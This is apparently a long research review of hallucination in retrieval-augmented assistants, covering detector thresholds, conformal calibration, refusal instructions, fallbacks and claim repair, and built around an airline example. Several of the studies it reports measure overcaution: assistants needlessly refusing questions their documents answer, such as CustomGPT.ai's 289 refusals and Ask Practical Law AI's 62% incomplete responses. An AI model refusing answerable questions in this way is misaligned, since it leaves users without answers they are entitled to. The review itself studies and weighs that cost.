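| Method | Bad answers stopped | Good answers stopped | Alarms that are right | Unfaithful share of answers shown |
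|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 40 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 30% | 1.2% |
| FaithJudge, FaithBench | 41 of 50 | 126 of 950 | 24% | 1.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge, RAGTruth questions | 43 of 50 | 194 of 950 | 18% | 0.9% |
| Trained Mistral model, RAGTruth questions | 35 of 50 | 82 of 950 | 30% | 1.7% |

The FaithBench row probably overstates false alarms, because ordinary answers are easier to judge. The RAGTruth rows would overstate them too if annotators missed some hallucinations. Newer judges may also do better. But for nine in ten alarms to be right at this error rate, a detector that caught 80% of bad answers could wrongly flag only about four or five of the 950 good ones, or 0.5%, and none of these methods comes close to that.

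A gate can be worthwhile even when most of the answers it stops are faithful. If each unfaithful answer lowers the score by *k* points, as in the earlier scoring of refusals, the gate in the worked example saves 40*k* points by stopping 40 unfaithful answers and loses 95 points by stopping 95 faithful ones, so it raises the total score once *k* exceeds about 2.4. If staff can check stopped answers before passengers see them, they read 135 answers instead of 1,000 and find 40 of the 50 unfaithful ones.

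### Setting the threshold

A tool's default threshold is a poor guide to how many answers it would block at a particular company. The airline would do better to collect a few hundred of its own assistant's answers, have at least two people label each one, and run the detector on them. It can then count how many bad and good answers each threshold would block, and choose a threshold based on how much harm each kind of mistake does. It should test that threshold on answers it didn't use to choose it.

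*Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026), a paper about the software company FlowX's approach, follows the last of these rules. It sets a threshold on RAGTruth's 15,090 training answers and applies it unchanged to 2,700 others. But it chooses the threshold with the highest F1, which counts a missed error and a false alarm equally. That threshold also depends on how common hallucinations are. About 43% of RAGTruth's answers contain one, so an airline with a rate of 5% would probably block far too many answers if it used the same threshold.

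Because unfaithful answers are rare, the airline would have to label many of its own answers to estimate the detector's recall precisely. Among 400 random answers, about 20 would be unfaithful. If the detector caught 16 of them, the estimated recall would be 80%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. The airline can find more errors by labelling extra answers that the detector scores as likely to be unfaithful, provided it corrects its estimates for this non-random selection.

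One threshold may not suit every kind of answer. With the same settings, Yu and colleagues' method had a precision of 0.877 on restaurant descriptions, 0.735 on answers to questions and 0.668 on summaries. *Grounding Probes* reports that its scores matched the true error rates well over the whole test set, but that the average gap within a single task was as large as 12 percentage points. The airline might set one threshold for short factual answers and another for comparisons, if it has enough labelled examples of each.

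### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration is a way to choose a threshold with a statistical guarantee. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a version that removes doubtful claims and keeps the rest of the answer. The paper uses it to test whether claims are factual, but the same steps can test whether the documents support them.

Say the airline has labelled every claim in 99 answers. For each answer, it finds the lowest threshold that would have removed all the unsupported claims, which is the score of the highest-scoring one. It sorts these 99 values. For a permitted error rate α, it takes the value in position

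⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where *n* is the number of labelled answers and the brackets mean rounding up. With α = 10%, that is the 90th lowest value. The system then deletes every claim in a new answer that doesn't score above this threshold. The guarantee is

*P*(every remaining claim is supported) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee holds because, if the new answer is of the same kind as the other 99, the threshold it needs is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among theirs, so that threshold has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th lowest of theirs.

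"Of the same kind" refers to an assumption called exchangeability, that shuffling the old and new answers together would not change the probabilities. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) lists ways this assumption can fail, including updates to the system after calibration and users who choose questions to defeat the system. It would fail if the airline switched to a new language model, and it could fail if a strike brought in thousands of unusual questions about cancellations. In Chen, Chen and colleagues' tests, the guarantee did not hold reliably when the questions changed or when the researchers added distracting material.

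The guarantee is also an average over all questions. A system could meet a 90% target overall while failing on 40% of comparisons, if comparisons were rare. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) proposes a version for cases where the mix of questions changes in unknown ways. The guarantee is measured against the labels, so if the labellers overlook the missing "most", the system may too.

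A strict factuality target can leave an answer empty, because an answer with no claims counts as fully supported. Chen, Chen and colleagues found that demanding high factuality often produced empty or uninformative answers. In the earlier example, the claim about the 90 days scored 0.95. If calibration produced a threshold of 0.97, the system would delete that claim along with the one about the original card. A strict target may also be impossible to guarantee with few labelled answers. A 1% error rate needs at least 99, so no finite threshold could guarantee it with the 82 examples in one of the *Black-Box Reliability Certification* tests.

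A gate for whole answers needs a different guarantee, that it will catch a chosen share of the unfaithful ones. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) describes how to get this guarantee using only labelled hallucinations. A detector gives higher scores to more suspicious answers, and the gate blocks answers that score at or above a threshold. With 599 labelled hallucinations and a target of 95%, the threshold is the 30th lowest score, because a new hallucination has at most a 30 in 600 chance of scoring below it. This guarantee doesn't limit false alarms, so a detector that can't tell faithful answers from unfaithful ones would meet the target by blocking nearly everything. At the airline's error rate of 5%, people would have to read about 12,000 answers to find 599 unfaithful ones.

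## Does refusing reduce hallucination in practice, and what does it cost?

Calibrating a detector can take thousands of labelled answers, but the airline can add a sentence or two to the prompt telling its assistant to refuse. This instruction works well when the refund page doesn't say where the money goes, but much less well when the page is out of date or easy to misread.

### One added instruction

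In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, a pilot study from November 2026, Vahid Mohammadi tested models on questions that the supplied material only partly covers. For example, a student asks whether an overseas degree qualifies her for a course, what English test score she needs, and whether an average of 70% is enough. If the material covers only the degree and the test, a good answer uses it for those two parts and notes that it doesn't cover the third.

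Mohammadi wrote five questions of this kind about UK immigration, international education and software. Each came with six versions of the material, covering one, two or all three parts, for 30 cases in total. He also built in tempting inferences. In one case, the material says that a visa holder pays a health surcharge and that family members have the same entitlement to healthcare, but it doesn't say what the surcharge covers. A model may answer that the whole family gets free healthcare.

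Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B answered each case five times with only the material. They then answered again with an added instruction to use nothing but the material and to say when it didn't cover a part. Claude Haiku 4.5 also acted as the judge, with these results:

| | Haiku, no instruction | Haiku, instruction | Llama, no instruction | Llama, instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovered parts answered with an unsupported claim | 71% | 0% | 90% | 6% |
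| Covered parts answered with an unsupported claim added | 25% | 2% | 26% | 8% |
| Covered parts not answered | 0% | 0% | 1% | 7% |

For Llama, the instruction prevented about 150 unsupported claims on uncovered parts and caused about 15 needless refusals. It therefore does more good than harm unless a needless refusal is at least ten times as harmful as an unsupported claim. For Haiku, the judge found no needless refusals.

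Haiku's zero is partly due to the test. The material was short and contained no irrelevant passages from a search, and one person wrote all 30 cases. Mohammadi acknowledges that cases this easy can't distinguish between strong models once they have the instruction.

Most of the errors that remained were overstatements. According to the material, most programmes require a test score of 6.5, but an answer called 6.5 "the score needed", dropping the word "most" as the refund answer had. Another answer gave a flat "no" to a user who asked whether job sites' terms allowed bots, although the material was that "many job sites prohibit bots". The instruction couldn't be expected to prevent these errors, because it was for cases where the material didn't cover the question, and here the material did.

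### Marking a partial refusal

Overstatements are also the errors that judges find hardest to detect. When Mohammadi had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, judge the same responses, the share of covered parts with an added claim rose from 2% to 17% for Haiku with the instruction, and from 8% to 19% for Llama. The share of uncovered parts with an unsupported claim barely changed, rising from 0% to 2% for Haiku and from 6% to 9% for Llama. Both sets of judgments support the finding that the instruction stops models from filling gaps, but the first judge undercounted the claims that models added to the covered parts.

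The new judge also changed the comparison between the models. With Haiku as the judge, Haiku handled 54% of all parts correctly without the instruction and Llama 44%. With Sonnet as the judge, the figures were 30% and 32%. The Haiku judge may have favoured its own answers, but it was lenient with Llama's too, and we can't tell from the data whether favouritism or general leniency explains the change.

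Mohammadi checked the judges by labelling 30 parts of responses generated with the instruction, without seeing the judges' verdicts. He agreed with Haiku on 20 and with Sonnet on 22. On rereading, he thought some of the disagreements were his own mistakes, such as marking a close paraphrase as an added claim. He was the only labeller and had written the rules, so a second reader might have labelled some parts differently.

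Ragas penalized partial refusals. Mohammadi ran it on 20 responses from earlier rounds of labelling, and it scored every one below 1, including the five he had judged free of unsupported claims. It counted "I don't have that information" as an unsupported statement, along with advice and calculations from supplied figures. He doesn't consider this a flaw, because Ragas measures whether a response stays within its context. But a developer using the score to compare two prompts could reject the one that made the assistant say what information the page lacked.

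### Missing passages and misleading ones

Mohammadi's material was incomplete but not intended to contain errors. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, by Yohanes Andre Setiawan, compares missing evidence with misleading evidence for the same questions. Setiawan drew 1,000 questions from the standard sets Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and gave three small open models five passages per question.

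In the missing condition, all five passages ranked highly in the search but lacked the answer. In the misleading condition, Setiawan took a passage containing the answer, replaced the answer with a wrong one of the same type, and put the passage among four that lacked the answer. In one passage, Setiawan changed the singer of "I'm Gonna Run Away from You" from Tami Lynn to Anne Archer. These replacements produced a usable passage for 532 of the questions.

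When told to refuse if the passages were insufficient, the models answered at most 1% of questions when the needed information was missing. When a passage was misleading, they answered 41.6% on average, and Llama 3.1 8B answered 74.3% of questions in the Natural Questions dataset. About 63% of the answers given under such instructions repeated the planted error, and only 3% were correct.

Setiawan tried five ways of getting the models to refuse:

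| Method | Misleading passage: answered | Needless refusals | Good passages: answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of refusing | 58.2% | 2.2% | 91.7% |
| Refuse if passages are insufficient | 41.6% | 8.7% | 79.3% |
| Reason about sufficiency first | 37.8% | 11.5% | 78.5% |
| Compare with an answer from memory | 13.3% | 55.7% | 33.4% |
| Check passages against that answer | 14.0% | 51.4% | 54.7% |

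The needless refusals occurred after Setiawan replaced two of the five passages with irrelevant ones. The model had answered the same questions correctly from good passages.

Even with good passages, the plain instruction stopped the models from answering 378 questions that they had answered without it, 173 correctly and 205 incorrectly. Under the penalty scoring used earlier, the instruction therefore improves the score only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.84 points. The true threshold may be higher, because the marking required an exact match and probably rejected some correct answers with different wording.

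The last two methods ask the model to answer again without any passages. One refuses if the model is confident and the two answers differ. The other refuses if an entailment model finds that a passage contradicts the answer from memory. Both catch many more misleading passages, but they also discard many good answers because the models got only 12% of the 532 questions right without passages. The entailment check also fails when the model's answer from memory is the same wrong answer given in the altered passage. Setiawan presents both methods as diagnostic tests and doesn't recommend using them in a product.

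The altered passage, like the airline's old voucher page, is sufficient to answer the question but wrong. Neither a faithfulness score nor an instruction about insufficient documents is designed to catch an answer that repeats it.

The near-perfect refusal rates in the missing condition may not hold in other setups. The 12 open models that Chen and colleagues tested refused far less often under a similar instruction. One possible reason is that Setiawan made the models fill in a field with "answer" or "abstain" before writing anything else, which forces a decision that an ordinary chat reply doesn't. The two studies also used different passages. All three of Setiawan's models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the result in the misleading condition may not apply to larger models, which might notice more of the altered passages.

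Other studies have found similar results. According to Mohammadi, the *Evidence Sufficiency Benchmark* by Hantian Zhang and Wentai Wu (2026) grades evidence on five levels, including partial support from which a reader can still infer the answer, and finds that models answer too readily when the evidence conflicts. *When Evidence Conflicts* by Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026) reports that swapping the order of a correct document and one that contradicted it changed between 11.4% and 25.2% of six open models' answers to health questions. In the hardest conditions, a refusal score that accounted for the conflict identified the safer answers better than the model's confidence did.

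*Confident but unsupported*, a study of drugs that may injure the liver, shows that a model's refusals depend closely on the evidence it receives. Telling models to use only the supplied evidence made them refuse more often when none of it was direct. When the researchers added the reference verdicts to that evidence, neither of the two models they tested refused on any of the 32 drugs. Answering is right when the evidence is sound, but Setiawan's models responded to false evidence in much the same way.

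Training a model to refuse doesn't reliably avoid these drawbacks. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026), training a model with passages in its prompt reduced needless refusals, but R-tuning, which teaches a model to say "I don't know", increased them. Better refusals also didn't necessarily bring higher accuracy or more reliable confidence scores.

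### Three commercial products

Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, tested finished products instead of bare models. They took 1,000 short factual questions and collected one web document for each. A later check found that 18 of the documents didn't contain the answer, and the researchers kept these to test whether a product would refuse. They loaded the same 1,000 documents into RAG products from OpenAI, Google and CustomGPT.ai, and asked every question three times in August 2026.

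When the products answered, they were right 97.0% to 98.0% of the time. The same OpenAI model without documents was right in 34.0% of its answers. The products differed much more in when they refused. The counts in this table, some of them worked out from published percentages, separate the 54 trials with absent answers from about 2,945 trials where the documents contained the answer:

| | OpenAI | Google Gemini | CustomGPT.ai |
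|---|---|---|---|
| Absent answer: product answered | 12 (22.2%) | 53 (98.1%) | 9 (16.7%) |
| Of those, factually wrong | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Answer in documents: refused | about 57 | under 10 | 289 |
| Answer in documents: wrong | about 51 | 70 | 64 |

CustomGPT.ai needlessly refused almost 10% of the questions that its documents answered, compared with about 2% for OpenAI. In 258 of its 289 needless refusals, the search had returned no sources to cite. Because the product had nothing to answer from, Do Rosario and colleagues count these as gaps that it handled correctly. But users still missed answers that were in the collection, and better search could recover many of them without lowering the product's threshold for answering.

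To rank the products, the researchers used the penalty scoring of Kalai and colleagues. They also counted every answer to an absent question as wrong, even if it was true:

| Penalty *k* | OpenAI | Google Gemini | CustomGPT.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain accuracy) | 0.948 | 0.968 | 0.866 |
| 1 | 0.925 | 0.916 | 0.840 |
| 4 | 0.862 | 0.793 | 0.767 |
| 9 | 0.757 | 0.588 | 0.645 |

Gemini has the highest plain accuracy because it answers nearly every question, but it ranks last when the penalty *k* is 9. OpenAI ranks first at every penalty in the table. At *k* = 4, however, its lead over Gemini narrowly missed the study's threshold for statistical significance, and the gap between Gemini and CustomGPT.ai could easily be due to chance.

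Gemini's drop to last place depends on counting true answers as errors. It correctly answered 33 questions whose answers were absent from the documents, presumably from its training. If those answers earned a point each, its score at *k* = 9 would be about 0.70, ahead of CustomGPT.ai at about 0.67. The strict count suits the airline, where a true answer from memory is mostly luck. For a general assistant, refusing all 53 of those questions would have avoided 20 wrong answers and lost 33 right ones, which is worthwhile only when *k* exceeds 1.65. On private documents, where training can't supply the right answer, Do Rosario and colleagues expect a product that never refuses to do worse, but they didn't test that.

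The products didn't receive the same instructions. OpenAI's and Google's were told to rely on the documents and given a phrase for declining. CustomGPT.ai's platform doesn't accept instructions with each question, so its product never received the phrase, yet it refused most often. Gemini had the phrase and still answered 53 of 54 absent questions. An instruction that brought Claude Haiku 4.5 to zero in Mohammadi's test may therefore not work with another model and a live search. The search may partly explain why Gemini answered so often. The collection contained a page chosen for each absent question, so Gemini probably received text on the right subject that lacked only the fact it needed.

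With only 18 absent questions, the study can't show which of the two more cautious products is better, because they differ by only one question, three versus four. The published 95% intervals run from 9.0% to 28.7% for CustomGPT.ai and from 13.2% to 34.9% for OpenAI. Both are probably too narrow, because the calculation counts three attempts at one question as three separate questions. Gemini's result is too far from both for these limitations to change that comparison.

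All three authors work for CustomGPT.ai, which they disclose. They had three models from different companies grade the answers blind, and they published their records. Their own product didn't rank first, but it had the lowest rate on the measure they emphasise most. A reader who cared more about needless refusals would rank it last of the three.

### Legal research tools

The best independent evidence on refusals in deployed tools comes from law. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on 202 legal questions. The companies' marketing had promised to avoid hallucinations or to provide "hallucination-free" citations. The researchers registered their questions in advance and graded every response by hand. A fourth person independently graded 48 responses and agreed with the original grades 85.4% of the time.

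They counted a response as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. "Incomplete" covers refusals and correct answers without citations:

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 41% | 25% | about 33% | about 45% |
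| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | about 18% | about half |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had similar hallucination rates, but Ask Practical Law AI left most questions without a complete answer. Many of its refusals came from its narrow collection, which contains practice articles by in-house lawyers and not the cases and statutes themselves. Those refusals may well have been justified, but when it did give a complete answer, it was wrong about as often as it was right.

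All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 working without documents, but Westlaw's and Practical Law's direct answers weren't significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Part of their advantage therefore came from answering fewer questions. The comparison also slightly favors them because the researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary. The questions were meant to be hard, so the rates don't estimate how often lawyers would encounter hallucinations in ordinary work.

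The tools have changed since the researchers tested them in spring 2024, so LLRX (2026), a law and technology site, advises caution. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still cites the range of 17% to 33% as evidence that legal RAG tools hallucinate. Both mention *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, in which a US appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025. One brief can't show how often such errors occur or how many times the tool refused.

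Newer tests don't fill that gap. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared four AI products with lawyers on 200 legal research questions. Accuracy made up half of a weighted average of three criteria, so the combined score doesn't show whether a product lost points by refusing or by being wrong. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders were missing from the test.

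For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its five criteria cover accuracy, sourcing, timeliness, consistency and balance, but don't include a refusal rate. The charity found many reliable answers, but also outdated facts presented as current and rules for one part of the UK presented as applying everywhere. Leaving out where a rule applies is the same kind of error as dropping "most" from a claim, and a chatbot that makes it is unlikely to detect a problem that would trigger a refusal.

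### Wrong answers with sources attached

In the commercial test, refusing had little visible effect on wrong answers to questions that the documents covered. CustomGPT.ai refused 289 of those questions and got 64 wrong. Gemini refused almost none and got 70 wrong. The products use different models, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it suggests that refusals mostly happened when the search had failed, and errors when it had found something.

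Of those wrong answers, 98% of CustomGPT.ai's cited sources and all of Gemini's had passages attached, according to do Rosario and colleagues. This doesn't show that the passages caused the errors. Gemini had passages attached to practically every answer, right or wrong, and most of CustomGPT.ai's correct answers presumably had sources too, since it usually refused when it had none. The percentages do show that refusing whenever the search came back empty would have prevented almost none of the errors.

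The legal study has clearer examples, because the researchers read the cited documents. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against unauthorised camping on state land and cited the decision in which the state's supreme court had struck it down. Ask Practical Law AI stated that courts apply the "undue burden" test to abortion laws, but cited three articles that discussed the end of that test, one with "Overturning of Roe" in its title. The retrieved documents contained enough to give the right answer, so both questions should have passed a check for sufficient context.

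Reasoning errors like these contributed to 28% of the hallucinated responses from Lexis+ AI, 61% from Westlaw and 49% from Ask Practical Law AI. Sources that didn't apply, such as a case from the wrong jurisdiction or one that a later court had overruled, contributed to between 23% and 38%, and poor search to between 20% and 47%. Some responses had more than one cause. Refusing could have prevented some of the hallucinations involving poor search if the tools had recognised that they had the wrong documents. Recognising this is hard even for systems built to check facts. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) reports that in one fact-checking competition, no system scored above 0.1 on claims whose evidence was insufficient or contradictory.

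The airline can therefore expect a refusal instruction to prevent many guesses about where a refund goes, provided it tests the instruction on its own model with questions that its pages don't answer. It shouldn't expect the instruction to stop the assistant from dropping "most" from the sentence about payment times or relying on the outdated voucher page. In both cases the assistant has a relevant page that appears to answer the question, as it does for most questions it answers correctly, so a threshold strict enough to stop those errors would probably also stop many correct answers.

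## Do fallbacks and automatic repairs reduce hallucination?

A check on the finished answer can catch some errors that a refusal instruction doesn't prevent, but the airline then has to decide what to send the passenger instead. The system could send her a refusal, ask a model for a new answer, or repair the claims that failed the check.

### A verdict on every answer

Filice, Haramaty and colleagues (2025), in *Generate but Verify*, study systems that return an answer together with a yes-or-no verdict on whether the passages support it. They call this task answering with faithfulness. If the verdict is no, the system discards the answer and uses a fallback. They measure such systems with their own versions of precision and recall:

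precision = faithful answers that passed / all answers that passed

recall = faithful answers that passed / questions that the passages can answer

Precision here describes the answers a system shows, whereas a detector's precision usually describes the answers it flags.

Suppose the airline's pages contain the answers to 80 of 100 questions. The assistant writes faithful answers to 72 of those 80, and the check passes 60 of the faithful answers along with 6 unfaithful ones. Precision is 60/66, or 0.91, and recall is 60/80, or 0.75. Ordinary recall for the check alone would be 60/72, or 0.83, which leaves out the eight questions where the assistant had the right page but didn't write a faithful answer. The new recall is the product of the rates for the two stages, 60/72 × 72/80 = 0.75.

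### Checking before or after the answer

Filice and colleagues tested six open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on three sets of short factual questions. The passages contained the answer to 82% of the questions in Natural Questions, 81% in NoMIRACL and 50% in BioASQ, a biomedical set. An answer counted as faithful if it matched the reference answer and the passages supported that reference. This measure works when a question has one right answer, but not for a reply like the refund answer, where the page supports only some of the claims.

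They compared two kinds of check. In the first, they asked the model before it answered whether the passages contained an answer. In the second, they tested afterwards whether any passage entailed that the model's answer was the answer to the question. A separate entailment model with under a billion parameters ran this second check for the smaller models, while the two largest models checked their own answers.

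Checking afterwards did better on average for all six models. With InstructRAG, a prompt that has the model reason about the passages first, F1 rose by 0.2 points out of 100 for Falcon 10B and by up to 4.2 for Qwen 72B, the smallest and largest gains. The smallest gains could be due to chance. Replacing the small entailment model with the Ragas score and Claude 3.5 Sonnet brought almost no improvement in a preliminary test, so a large judge may be unnecessary for answers this short.

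For large models, an instruction to reply "don't know" when the passages lacked the answer worked nearly as well as the best check. With Qwen 72B, the instruction scored 71.8 and the best check scored 72.5. With the smaller Llama 3B, the instruction scored only 29.3, while the best check scored 59.0. An instruction also gives the developer no threshold to adjust, which matters because a medical service might want higher precision than a shop.

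Checking after the answer was written also better predicted whether the passages were sufficient. This seems to conflict with the tests of RINSE, where four methods that examined a finished answer were barely better than chance at ranking sufficient evidence above insufficient evidence. But the methods and questions differed, and the check before answering in *Generate but Verify* was a single yes-or-no prompt. The result shows only that checking afterwards beats that prompt, and it may not beat a purpose-built scorer like RINSE.

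A similar caution applies to refusals. Joren and colleagues combined a sufficiency label with the model's confidence to decide when to refuse. When Filice and colleagues replaced the label with their own later check, the trade-off between coverage and selective accuracy improved for all five models they tested. However, the sufficiency prompt in Filice and colleagues' appendix swaps the definitions of its two labels, though its worked examples use them correctly. This error may have worsened the older method's results.

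### When a better check makes a better system

*Generate but Verify* includes a theorem about fallbacks. Let ρ be the share of questions that the passages can answer, *P* the precision and *R* the recall. A faithful answer that passes is worth 1 and an unfaithful one 0. The fallback is worth *f* on average. The share of questions with a faithful answer that passes is ρ*R*, and the share with any answer that passes is ρ*R*/*P*. The fallback handles the rest, so the average value is

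*U* = ρ*R* + (1 − ρ*R*/*P*)*f*

In the airline example, 60 faithful answers pass and 34 questions go to the fallback. If a refusal is worth 0.3, the total is 60 + 34 × 0.3 = 70.2, or 0.702 per question. Filice and colleagues conclude that, with the same fallback, a system with higher precision and higher recall always has a higher *U*.

The proof assumes that the fallback is equally good on questions that pass the check and on those that fail it. This is exactly true of a refusal with a fixed value, but it may be false for a second model, which could struggle with the same questions as the first. Filice and colleagues construct an extreme case in which the fallback is right on almost exactly the questions that the passages can answer. A check with 99% precision and recall then uses the fallback only when the fallback is wrong, and the system scores 49.5%, compared with 50.5% using a check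 with 1% precision and recall.

The theorem also holds only if precision is higher than *f*, a condition the paper doesn't state. Otherwise, each extra answer that passes lowers the average. Scoring a refusal as *f* is equivalent to a penalty of *k* = *f*/(1 − *f*) for a wrong answer, so *f* = 0.9 means *k* = 9. At that value, a check that passes 72 faithful answers and 18 unfaithful ones scores 72 + 10 × 0.9 = 81. A check that passes 24 and 8 has lower precision and recall, but it scores 24 + 68 × 0.9 = 85.2. Refusing all 100 questions would score 90. The airline therefore can't assume that a better check makes its assistant worth using when errors carry a heavy penalty.

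### Answering again from memory

One fallback that Filice and colleagues tested was the model's own memory. When the check failed an answer, the same model answered again without any passages. They measured accuracy as the share of answers that matched the reference, whether or not the passages supported them. On BioASQ, accuracy changed by these numbers of percentage points:

| Model | Check before answering | Check after answering | After: passages have the answer | After: passages lack it |
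|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | +7.4 | +10.4 | +6.0 | +14.7 |
| Qwen 72B | +4.3 | +8.1 | +4.2 | +11.9 |
| Llama 8B | +1.3 | +3.1 | −1.5 | +7.8 |
| Llama 3B | −0.1 | +2.3 | +0.7 | +4.0 |
| Falcon 10B | +0.5 | +0.2 | −0.8 | +1.3 |
| Falcon 3B | 0.0 | +0.1 | −0.3 | +0.4 |

The gains for the two largest models may be somewhat smaller than this. The published final accuracies imply different starting accuracies for the two checks. Measured from the higher one, the later check would have added about 8.7 points for Llama 70B and 6.5 for Qwen 72B.

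BioASQ suited this fallback because the researchers used every question twice, once with a passage that contained the answer and once without. On the other two sets, where the passages contained the answer to about four in five questions, no model gained more than 1.5 points. Small models gained little on any of the three sets, presumably because they retain less biomedical research from training.

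The original prompt already allowed the models to answer from their training when the passages didn't help. The improvement therefore probably came from removing the passages, since irrelevant text can make a model miss a question it would otherwise answer correctly. That would also explain why Llama 70B gained six points even on questions whose passages contained the answer.

The fallback raised accuracy by answering without relying on the sources. All of Llama 70B's 14.7-point gain comes from correct replies that the passages don't support. This might be acceptable in a biomedical assistant that tells readers which answers have no source, but the airline could end up showing the same sentence that its check had just blocked.

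The check that worked best with the memory fallback was also not the best judge of faithfulness. Dual Generation compares the model's confidence with and without the passages. For Llama 70B, it did not make answers more faithful than having no check. But on BioASQ it gave the highest accuracy with the memory fallback, 77.7% compared with 75.9% for the entailment check. It did better because it estimated whether to trust the answer based on the passages or the one from memory, rather than whether the passages supported the first answer.

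### Passing the question to a larger model

Another fallback sends the question and the same passages to a larger model. Falcon 3B answered about 61% of Natural Questions correctly. When Llama 70B replaced the 20% of its answers that looked least faithful, accuracy rose to 67.0% with the later check selecting the answers and 63.7% with the earlier one. Llama 70B alone reached 69.5%, so the later check gave about 70% of the gain from using the larger model on every question.

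The airline could use this to save money, and a model that still has the refund page is a safer fallback than one answering from memory. But the larger model could also draw on its own knowledge, and the accuracy figures don't show how many of its correct answers were supported by the passages. If the page doesn't cover where refunds go, a larger model may just be more likely to guess right.

### Deleting, quoting or rewriting the faulty claims

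Every fallback described so far discards the whole answer. In the Leiden University study *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) tried to fix only the faulty claims. Their detector flagged 916 of the 2,700 test answers in RAGTruth. By RAGTruth's labels, 740 of those contained a hallucination and 176 didn't. The detector missed another 203 answers with hallucinations, so those went unrepaired.

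A program split the 916 answers into 7,926 claims. Another model, Qwen 2.5 32B, acted as verifier and estimated the probability that the source supported each one. The 3,014 claims with a probability below 0.5 went to repair, which took three forms:

- Deletion removed the claim.
- Substitution replaced it with the piece of source text that shared the most words with it.
- Rewriting had a smaller model reword it.

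Any new text couldn't contain a number, date or name that was missing from the source, and the verifier had to accept it. If a rewrite failed, the system tried substitution, then deletion if that failed too.

In one news summary, a claim included the date of a woman's arrest and the 15 years in prison she could face. The source supported only the prison term. Deleting the claim removed both details, while the other two repairs removed only the date.

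Three models then judged whether each answer contained any unsupported text:

| | Unrepaired | Deletion | Substitution | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated, Qwen 2.5 32B | 93.6% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 65.2% |
| Hallucinated, Llama 3.1 70B | 91.4% | 65.3% | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| Hallucinated, Gemma 2 27B | 99.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 97.7% |
| Original length kept | 100% | 64% | about 75% | 80% |

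Deletion lowered the judged rate by 39, 26 and 4 percentage points, and rewriting lowered it by 28, 21 and 2. The repairs differ less in practice than in name. Many replacements failed the further check, so the rewriting version still deleted 1,642 of the 3,014 claims, and the substitution version deleted 2,248.

All three judges ranked the repairs in the same order, so the ranking is fairly trustworthy, but the effect sizes are much less so. Cohen's kappa between pairs of judges ranged from 0.07 to 0.48. Before any repair, the judges rejected 74%, 78% and 98% of the 176 answers that human annotators had passed as clean. Qwen, the judge that showed the largest improvement, was also the verifier, so its scores partly reflected the removal of claims it had flagged.

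Some of the improvement also comes from having less text to judge. Deletion removed 38% of all claims. If an answer contained one unsupported claim, deleting 38% of its claims at random would remove the error 38% of the time. The verifier found errors much better than random selection would, but the study had no random-deletion control to measure how much the verifier's choices added.

Keeping more text does not mean keeping more information. One restaurant description claimed, without support, that the ambience was classy, casual and trendy. Substitution replaced this claim with a sentence from the source that called the menu "too scattered and overwhelming". The new sentence is faithful, and the study's measure counts it as retained text, but the reader now gets a complaint about the menu instead of a description of the atmosphere. The same could happen to the sentence about the original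 card. The refund page has no matching sentence, so the replacement might be "Vouchers cannot be refunded".

Deleting errors from instructions can also remove steps the user needs. One answer included a step to scroll down to the "Default browser" section, which the source called "Web browser". Rewriting corrected the name, but deletion removed the step, so a user following the remaining instructions might get stuck.

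### Repairs to sound answers

Most of the claims that the verifier sent for repair were not errors, according to RAGTruth's labels. Mulakkayala and colleagues could match 6,921 of the claims to those labels. The verifier flagged 2,584 of them, of which 1,035 were labelled unsupported. Its precision was 0.40 and its recall was 0.86. The true precision is probably higher, because RAGTruth's annotators missed many errors.

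Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 would have kept 451 of the sound claims from being flagged, but it would also have missed 83 more unsupported ones. Even then, more than half of the flagged claims would have been sound. With the threshold used, 50% of the claims in answers to questions were sent for repair, compared with 34% of those in summaries.

As a result, the system edited 83.5% of the answers that annotators had labelled clean. Deletion removed an average of 2.7 claims from each of these edited answers. Some of the edits may have removed errors that the annotators overlooked, but the number can't be determined from the study.

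Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, found a similar weakness when they checked the verifier's decisions by hand. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about heart disease from memory. The verifier, a smaller model called GPT-4.1 mini, then compared each claim with passages from European guidelines, and the system rewrote the claims it rejected. The researchers ran this process three times with each of four search methods.

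They examined all 606 of the verifier's initial rejections and found that only 284 were true hallucinations, each confirmed by a doctor. Another 235 were the verifier's mistakes, 50 came from differences between sources, and 37 came from differences between editions of a guideline, similar to the difference between the airline's old and new voucher pages.

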